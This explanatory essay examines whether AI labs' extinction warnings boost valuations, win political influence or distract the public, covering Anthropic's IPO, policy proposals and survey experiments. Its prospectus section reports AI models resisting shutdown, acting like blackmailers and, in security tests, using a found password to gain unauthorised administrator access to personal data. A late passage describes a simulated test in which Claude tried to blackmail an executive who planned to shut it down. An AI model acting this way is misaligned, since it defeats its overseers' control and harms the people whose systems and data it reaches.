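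Revenue growth alone could explain most of the recent rise in Anthropic's valuation. The company was valued at $965 billion in its private round in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), and at about 55 percent more when it floated in November. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. Multiplying each quarter's revenue by four gives a valuation of about 21 times yearly revenue in May and 22 times in November. These estimates are rough, but they leave little of the increase to attribute to Coxon, Hubinger or Amodei's September essay.

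Critics could reply that paying more than 20 times a company's yearly revenue is extravagant, and that years of talk about world-changing machines made it seem normal. The change since May doesn't rule this out. But rapid growth is an ordinary reason to pay a high price, and a company whose revenue kept growing by 45 percent a quarter would more than quadruple its sales in a year. Investors also seemed to watch the growth closely. Mowshowitz calls the third quarter's growth disappointing by Anthropic's standards, and says prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as a company's future value, marked Anthropic down by about 4 percent on the news.

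The table also contains a counterexample, because Amodei published his most optimistic essay while Anthropic was trying to raise money. He was also optimistic in the video that Anthropic showed to prospective investors before its flotation, saying AI could bring "an age of miracles", even though they were the audience most likely to pay for frightening claims. He added that the company had to manage the risks carefully.

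### The two flotations

OpenAI has yet to sell shares to the public, but in June 2026 it filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock market. *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (CBS News) gave its valuation as $852 billion. In September, days after Coxon's resignation, Altman said the IPO wouldn't happen in 2026 because OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment and on how companies and governments could work together, and he called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

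Altman gave the public alarm in September as a reason to delay selling shares. If alarm raised valuations, that month would have been a good time to sell. He may have had other reasons to wait, since citing safety makes a company look better than admitting that its accounts or products aren't ready.

Anthropic went ahead with its IPO, announcing a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). The prospectus became public on 26 October. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reported that on 18 November the company priced its shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and increased the number on sale from 825 million to 980 million. The sale raised about $81 billion, more than any previous IPO. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 the next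 day, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, before falling back to around $95.

Some professional investors thought the shares were too expensive. Will Hobbs, the chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, told Newsweek that it was unclear how large the market was or how well Anthropic could defend its position. The billionaire Ken Fisher advised people to wait, since shares are often a better buy long after a company goes public. In Krudy's report, neither man mentions a catastrophe as a reason to buy or to stay away.

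### What the prospectus tells investors

Before the filing became public, journalists wondered how lawyers would describe the risk of extinction in it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor". The State of AI predicted that the lawyers would present it as a risk of regulation, liability and damage to the company's reputation, because securities law assumes that the worst outcome for an investor is losing money.

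The prediction was half right. Anthropic wrote openly about existential risks and acknowledged that people at the company share the concern, but it treated most alignment failures as business problems.

The details are still unusual. Nolan reports a warning that AI systems could protect themselves or misunderstand their goals, and then do large-scale harm without human involvement. Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, which could make it harder for the company to measure their alignment. The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses from a large enough catastrophe.

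According to Mills, Anthropic also told investors that AI models, including its own, had already behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. Four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that these models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

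Many of the other risks are commercial. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power, some of it under contracts that require minimum payments even if customers leave. Missing certain obligations could trigger defaults under other agreements. The length of the list is also weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because the list from the quantum computing company Quantinuum was almost three-quarters as long.

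American law requires anyone selling shares to the public to describe the main risks, and buyers can sue if the document leaves out something important. A company therefore has less freedom over these warnings than over an advertisement, although critics might read them as one. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, as Nolan notes, and colleagues have published their own estimates. If Anthropic had said nothing about this risk and a disaster followed, its lawyers would have had to explain why its chief executive's estimate didn't matter to investors.

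The legal duty explains why the warning is there, but not how investors read it. Some may have been impressed that a company needed to mention extinction. AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reported that the same filing showed fast-growing sales, so strong demand for the shares doesn't reveal which part of it persuaded buyers. The demand does suggest that the roughly 90 pages of risks didn't deter many investors.

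The prospectus also has a narrower purpose than a public warning. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to people other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

### Fear as a deterrent

In early 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia complained that AI skeptics were "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would improve it. *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and the other AI kingpins* (Maney, 2026) quotes the remark from the New York Times, along with Altman's complaint that society was adopting AI more slowly than he had expected.

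Maney replies that the executives caused this themselves by exaggerating what AI could do while telling people that it threatened their livelihoods, as when Amodei predicted that it could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He argues that a new product catches on when it works reliably and people understand why they need it. If it requires too much of them at once, it can meet weak demand, as the Segway scooter did, or a backlash like the one against nuclear power in the 1980s.

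Maney, who advises companies on how to create markets for new products, thinks the warnings are bad marketing. The nuclear example is a particular problem for the claim that the bomb comparison sells AI, because fear did the nuclear industry no good. But Maney mostly discusses customers and jobs rather than investors and extinction, and concedes that demand for AI isn't weak. Huang offers no figures, and Anthropic's record flotation later that year makes it hard to believe that fear was keeping much capital away.

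Fear could also lower a company's value by changing how the company behaves. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this could lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Anyone who believes Amodei means his warnings should expect him to give up some profit because of them. A cynical warning would therefore be worth more to shareholders than a sincere one, if investors could tell the difference.

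The warnings may scare off cautious investors while attracting those who like enormous bets. The effect on AI companies' valuations depends on which group has more money to invest.

### How an event study would work

Economists can try to isolate the effect of a piece of news with an event study. They start by measuring how a share usually moves with the market over a long period, often several months. They then use this relationship to predict the share's return on the day of the news, and subtract the prediction from what actually happened:

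abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share price responds to the market, and α is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move. Suppose a lab's shares have a β of 1.5 and an α of zero. On the day its chief executive warns of extinction, the market rises by 1 percent and the shares rise by 4 percent. The market accounts for 1.5 percentage points of that rise, so the abnormal return is 2.5 percent.

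That could still be chance, since a gap of 2.5 percentage points is unremarkable if the shares typically stray from the prediction by 3 points a day. But chance would be a poor explanation if the gap averaged 2.5 points over 25 separate warnings. Random movements tend to cancel out, so the typical error in the average would be only 3 divided by the square root of 25, or 0.6 points.

Much of Amodei's announcement of the training delay on 30 November should have been bad news for Anthropic's shareholders. Besides delaying its next model, the company was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to work such as alignment and security, and Amodei was asking for laws that would slow the whole industry. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened. *U.S. stocks end higher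 last day of November as tech leads rebound* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that they closed up 15.86 percent, while the Nasdaq index rose 1.45 percent. The shares had traded for only six days when Amodei made the announcement, too few to estimate reliably how much they normally moved with the market. But even if they normally moved twice as much as the Nasdaq, about 13 percentage points of the rise would be unexplained.

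Those 13 points cannot safely be credited to the essay. Over the weekend, people in the industry had been spreading rumours that Anthropic's AI had broken encryption that protects much of the internet. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributed the rise mainly to these rumours. The shares had also gained 10.98 percent on the previous trading day, before the essay appeared, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). Earlier that week they had traded in the $70s, well below the offer price, so the price was already volatile enough to rise this much with little help from the essay.

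If the rumours did raise the price, that supports part of the critics' argument, because investors paid more for a company whose AI might have become dangerous. But by Monday evening it was clear that Anthropic had found weaknesses in newer encryption standards meant to withstand future quantum computers, a much less urgent problem. Tangermann (2026) noted in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* that the shares held their gains on Tuesday morning, so investors may have cared more about the technical achievement, or the publicity, than about the danger. Investors evidently also reward signs of capability that aren't frightening, since shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.35 percent that Monday after the investment bank Jefferies ranked one of its models among the best.

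A useful study would need many warnings that arrived without other news, and would compare how share prices responded to them and to announcements of impressive but harmless results. It should also include competitors' shares. If a warning makes AI in general seem more powerful, other AI developers' shares should rise too, but if investors think it will lead to rules that favour the largest labs, smaller developers' shares should fall. Even then, an event study measures only the response to new information, so it would miss the effect if Amodei's years of warnings had gradually convinced investors that AI was worth trillions.

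## Whether the comparison wins influence with the state

Governments' opinion of AI, like investors', is worth money to a lab, because governments buy AI, write the rules for it and decide who may export the chips it runs on. They also have a particular reason to listen when someone compares a technology to the atomic bomb.

The argument is roughly that if AI is like a weapon, it is the state's concern. The state can't build frontier models itself, the argument goes, so it needs the few companies that can, and those companies can expect contracts, protection from foreign rivals and a say in writing the rules.

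Access to officials does not guarantee favourable rules, though. A chief executive can meet the president and get nothing he wanted. A company can also get the light regulation it prefers simply because the officials in charge dislike regulation. To show that bomb comparisons bring labs more than access, critics need cases where a lab used one to ask for something that would benefit it, and got it.

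### How safe is safe enough

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the fullest scholarly case that the comparison wins influence with the state. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power, and devised some of the first methods for analysing the risks of such technologies.

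Starr thought engineers could estimate how many people a reactor was likely to kill, but that in a democracy the public's representatives should decide how many deaths were tolerable. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, about the level of risk that people accept in everyday life.

No government has set a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the labs and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with their own standards, a practice the two writers call "safety revisionism". In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The labs apply the term to claims that, for example, a model won't cause a large-scale catastrophe, but they don't define a catastrophe or set a maximum acceptable probability for one. By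 contrast, the top grade in an established engineering scale allows a protective system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

The arms race makes delay look more dangerous than deploying an unreliable system. If America has to beat China to powerful AI, the armed forces can justify using models that would fail ordinary military tests. One of the paper's examples is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group meant to work out how to evaluate these models for defence. It looked at their general capabilities instead of their safety in specific uses, and the Pentagon then replaced it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Khlaaf and Myers West also reject the nuclear parallel. They regard AI as a tool for supporting decisions and automating tasks, not a weapon, and point out that nobody can demonstrate its military power as plainly as a bomb's.

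Khlaaf and Myers West identify a kind of influence that contracts and lobbying records would miss, since a company that defines the test has shaped the rules before anyone drafts a law. But they show that companies had this opportunity more clearly than they show how the warnings helped companies use it. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors. Vance wanted to win the race but dismissed the danger, so officials can evidently accept the arms race argument without believing any warning about extinction. Others resisted both, including the Navy's chief information officer, whom Khlaaf and Myers West themselves quote and who did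 not recommend commercial models for operational use.

The low end of Amodei's estimate is a 10 percent chance that AI destroys humanity. Spread over 20 years, even that would expose each person to a risk of about 0.5 percent a year, some 50 times Starr's upper limit. A regulator who believed Amodei and applied Starr's standard would shut the frontier labs down. The labs benefit from the comparison with the bomb only if governments accept it without the safety standards that came with nuclear technology, which is what Khlaaf and Myers West accuse the labs of wanting.

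### Licences, SB 1047 and another Manhattan Project

On 16 May 2023, six days before OpenAI proposed an international inspectorate, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. The agency could withdraw the licence of any developer that broke its safety standards.

Critics replied that OpenAI wanted a moat, business slang for whatever stops rivals from taking a company's customers. In a memo leaked earlier that month, a Google engineer had argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had one, because free open-source models were catching up. A licence that only a rich company could obtain would give OpenAI a moat. Altman told the senators that he didn't want the rules to hold back start-ups or open-source projects, but a threshold that exempts them today could cover them as their models improve.

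Congress didn't create the agency, and Altman changed his position. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing powerful models. This looks like a company adapting to a government that disliked regulation, rather than one whose warnings had won it protection.

SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, was a better test of what the companies wanted, because it had a real chance of becoming law. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow safety plans, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

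Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it, and Swoboda and colleagues cite the veto as evidence against the distraction claim.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is hard to explain if the company wanted heavy regulation to keep out competitors. It fits better with the theory that companies welcome rules for future systems and resist rules for the ones they are about to build. But start-up investors and companies that had never warned of extinction also lobbied against the bill, so Newsom's veto doesn't show that the warnings gave anyone influence over him.

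In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence before anyone else. It wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud computing and data centre companies.

The recommendation is a strong example of what critics think the comparison is for. Still, there is no sign that the frontier labs wrote it, though one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces. The commission was worried about losing to China, and it proposed building the technology faster, which would have alarmed someone who signed the extinction statement in good faith. In this case, national ambition rather than fear of AI might have brought the industry money.

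### Suppliers the state can replace

In January 2026, Amodei likened the danger of selling advanced AI chips to China to that of selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The Trump administration had just cleared the way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China.

This is probably the clearest case of a bomb comparison used to support a request that would help the speaker's company. Anthropic's Chinese rivals are short of chips, and a ban would reduce Nvidia's sales, not Anthropic's. Amodei had held the same view for years and argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* for keeping chips from adversaries, so the comparison could be both sincere and useful to Anthropic. But it didn't persuade the administration to reverse its decision. In November Amodei was still asking Congress for tighter controls through three bills, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

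The labs have had more success with contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is small compared with Anthropic's revenue, though military work can also impress other customers.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He also threatened to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry. At the end of February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's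 products, and Hegseth applied the label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and Anthropic later sued.

Hegseth's threats seem inconsistent, because a government wouldn't normally force a company it considers a security risk to supply its armed forces. The threat of compulsion suggests that officials thought they needed Claude. But they could still punish Anthropic, because OpenAI was ready to take its place. Comparing AI to the bomb can make the technology seem indispensable without making any particular lab indispensable, so the government may give the contract to a competitor of the company that made the comparison.

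The dispute also complicates Khlaaf and Myers West's account, in which the labs persuade the military to lower its standards. Anthropic wanted a restriction that the military wanted to remove. One of Amodei's reasons was that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which is close to Khlaaf and Myers West's own view.

The episode supports a common reply to the marketing charge. A government that believed the bomb comparison might take over the companies, which their owners probably wouldn't want. Nuclear history offers some support for this reply. DuPont built the reactors that made the Manhattan Project's plutonium for a fee of one dollar above its costs. In 1946 Congress gave the government a monopoly on fissile material and the plants that produced it, and didn't relax that monopoly until 1954.

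Weapons makers can also profit from working with the state. General Electric took over DuPont's reactors in 1946, got a publicly funded nuclear research laboratory as part of the deal, and later sold power stations around the world. Owners of AI labs who expect similar treatment might think the comparison is worth the risk.

The possibility of a government takeover makes the comparison a dangerous sales strategy, but the companies may still have benefited from it. The danger seems more real than in 2023. Besides Hegseth's threat of compulsion, the National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 to pause their cryptography research.

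### A seat at the White House

For most of Trump's second term, officials treated extinction warnings as a trick. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

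Warnings from the heads of several labs in September 2026 initially won them little more influence with the government. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington. Then, on 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

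Many critics had feared self-policing. Two weeks earlier, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition. Karpf thought that taking Amodei's writing seriously was a reason to stop trusting him with so much power. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulations.

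But the accord is weak evidence that the warnings won the companies lenient treatment. Meta and Nvidia signed it on the same terms, although Zuckerberg and Huang have spent years playing down the danger. The administration also preferred light regulation long before the September alarm. If the alarm changed anything, it probably made the arrangement stricter. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

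The companies' standing in Washington didn't improve much after the signing. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that even officials and lawmakers who favour AI had come to see the industry's leaders as a political liability, and wished they would build their products safely and stop talking about catastrophe. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, said that billionaires couldn't be trusted to keep people safe. Anthropic and OpenAI were both targets of a developing Federal Trade Commission investigation.

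Officials' more specific complaint about Anthropic was that Amodei had attended the White House gathering without mentioning that his company's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic told the government about the incidents on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews. Whichever account is right, Amodei's access to the White House had given officials another reason to distrust him.

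A joint slowdown would also require a favour from the state, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let the labs discuss safety. Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. If the subscribers are right, the warnings help companies withhold AI, which is nearly the opposite of using fear to sell more of it. A broad waiver could let the largest labs coordinate for reasons unrelated to safety, so critics have grounds to watch this request closely. The lawsuit doesn't prove that such an agreement exists, but it shows that calling for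 a slowdown can get companies sued.

### Amodei's plan for a law

The best test of the state claim is a proposal that Amodei published on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for federal legislation, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes most of the provisions:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
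- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier lab with roughly the access of an employee.
- A lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its future models.
- An agency would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

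The government could stop training runs and internal use as well as commercial releases. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this power close to a "license to train". It goes further than the licences Altman wanted in 2023, which critics had already called a moat. Altman and Brockman published their own essay the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Parekh notes that their essay gave the government no role in enforcing those limits.

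Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". He wrote that big labs could absorb the plan's fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the many small custom models businesses now use could not support those costs. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his response in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

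The economic part of the argument is sound, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If assessments, audits and resident evaluators cost a developer $50 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 10 percent of it on them. Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 percent, since its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $67 billion a year.

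Whether small companies would face these costs depends on who the law covers. Amodei writes about frontier models and the companies that build them. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an earlier draft bill from Anthropic had a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and a revenue test of $500 million. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. A similar rule would spare most of the businesses Sacks describes but burden mid-sized companies trying to catch up with the leaders. It would also leave a gap for smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, which worry safety advocates.

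A government power to stop training runs does not protect a large company the way fixed costs do, and Anthropic would be among the first companies exposed to it. The waiting period would also hurt the lab with the strongest model most, because that is the model it would most want to use to develop the next one. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These parts of the plan fit what Amodei had said in August, that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that put frontier companies at a disadvantage, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

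The plan could still favour Anthropic in a way that Sacks didn't mention. In September Amodei considered limiting the computing power that labs spend on research into new capabilities, but he now prefers thresholds that a lab can pass by showing that its safety measures are good enough. Anthropic has spent years preparing such evidence and might pass more easily than its rivals. Khlaaf and Myers West also fear that an agency without enough experts of its own might borrow the labs' definitions of safety. Lifland would rather cap the computing power. He thinks that contested judgements about which models to block are unavoidable, but he would still let the government block models because he trusts the companies even less.

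A company risks little by proposing a strict law that Congress is unlikely to pass soon. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing there were no new laws. Anthropic's private requests are therefore more revealing. In October, *Politico* obtained a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) describe the bill's terms, which differ sharply from those Amodei proposed six weeks later.

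| | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's essay, 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounds for blocking a model** | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | An "unacceptable risk to the public" |
| **Who decides** | A federal court, after a petition from the Commerce Department | The government, through a "well-defined administrative process" |
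| **Who tests models** | Evaluators who certify themselves, and whom the labs may pay | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| **State laws on frontier AI** | Federal law overrides them | States can go further in most areas |

Under the draft, the court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, pointed out that the court would not have to consider the harm of not blocking the model. State courts and legislatures would lose the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risks, so Calvin thought the bill might make dangerous models harder to stop. Hashim credited the draft with good provisions on security and on models that escape their developers' control, but found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had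 introduced in July.

The best evidence for the claim that the comparison wins influence with the state comes from Anthropic. For years it had argued that leading the field would give it influence in Washington, which it could use to push for strong safety laws. Once it had that influence, it asked for a bill that would have protected it from both regulators and the states.

Anthropic's spokesperson said that the bill contained the proposals the company had been advocating since June. Its public framework from that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, accepted that federal law could override state rules if it did so narrowly. But Amodei also wrote in June that the government should block or reverse the release of models that didn't meet "high standards of safety", as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That is a much lower threshold for government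 action than an imminent risk of 50 casualties.

Hashim argues that Anthropic was trying to protect itself because the executive branch had treated it capriciously. After its dispute with the Pentagon, the company had good reason to want a court to check the government's power over it. A company can believe that AI needs strict regulation and still fear how this administration would use the power to regulate it. But Anthropic's draft would also have restricted every later administration.

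Anthropic isn't alone in wanting federal law to replace state law. In June 2026, the week Altman met congressional leaders, a frontier developer published a blueprint that would write the main state laws on frontier AI into federal law and stop states from making their own. The Institute for Security and Technology analysed it in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, thinks that blocking the states is what OpenAI ultimately wants. Congress was already considering the idea, and a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released that month would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Overriding state laws may be the issue on which the labs come closest to getting a rule that favours them, but Congress hasn't passed one.

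Safety advocates, whose warnings supposedly serve the labs, did the most damage to Anthropic's bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported their objections and the company's promise to change the bill. Anthropic's head of federal affairs admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a federal law that would mainly set a minimum standard and leave companies liable for the harm they cause even if they comply with it. He also announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run as a first step toward following his own principles.

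Between the two documents, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, which made stricter legislation more likely and a lenient bill less useful. Amodei may have listened to his critics, or noticed that the politics had changed. The bill Anthropic's lobbyists take to the new Congress in January will be better evidence of what the company wants than either document.

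## How audiences respond to warnings

Critics say warnings of extinction make people overestimate AI's power and care less about the harm it already does. Researchers can test both claims by showing a warning to only some people, then asking everyone the same questions.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, carried out the main test of the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

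Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that groups of participants would differ only in what they read about. Some participants read five headlines, each with the opening of its story, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

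The extinction headlines made people more concerned about extinction. Ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. Concern about immediate harms didn't fall. Ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 points in June, though the June rise could be chance given how many effects Hoes and Gilardi tested.

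Only one result, from the May experiment, suggests that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms. People who had read the extinction headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. But they also rated those harms slightly more likely, and neither difference reappeared in the larger June experiment. Participants in June also considered immediate harms much more likely than existential ones.

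*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post sympathetic to safety advocates, concluded from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. Her wording fits the evidence better, because participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, while newspaper readers have seen such headlines for years. Participants also rated each problem separately, so they could be very worried about all of them. Ryan Calo argued that money and attention are limited. A harder test of the distraction claim would therefore ask people to divide a fixed budget among AI's problems.

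### Legislators, journalists and funders

The public may be able to worry about several things at once, but a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. A lawmaker might care as much as ever about biased software and still use the available hearing time to discuss extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Swoboda and colleagues doubted the premise that attention to one AI risk comes at the expense of another, but it seems most plausible for institutions.

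The evidence about institutions is thin and mixed. At the British government's international summit on AI safety in November 2023, three of the four sessions on risk were about extreme dangers from advanced AI. The organisers said existing bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, covered bias, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's previous grant to the group, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years. Nobody knows what these budgets and agendas would have been without the extinction statement.

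On average, existential risks from AI get too little news coverage to have displaced much else. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to classify the AI risks in a large collection of news stories, and existential risks made up about 3.5 percent of the total. The average could hide weeks when the subject dominated the news, and the research predates the coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation.

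### Fear and perceived capability

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used much longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They surveyed 815 Americans with no background in computer science before and after they read seven or eight pages taken from three articles.

Hou and colleagues mainly asked whether it matters if writers describe AI in human terms. Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. One version of a passage said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Richard Seymour may still be right to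 complain that words like "goal" mislead people, but reading such words in one session doesn't seem to change many opinions.

A fifth group, of 97 people, read about AI's dangers. Their texts included a passage in which the Center for AI Safety said that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons", and an article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, in which he recalled paraphrasing Oppenheimer. They also read Anthropic's account of a simulated test in which Claude tried to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down.

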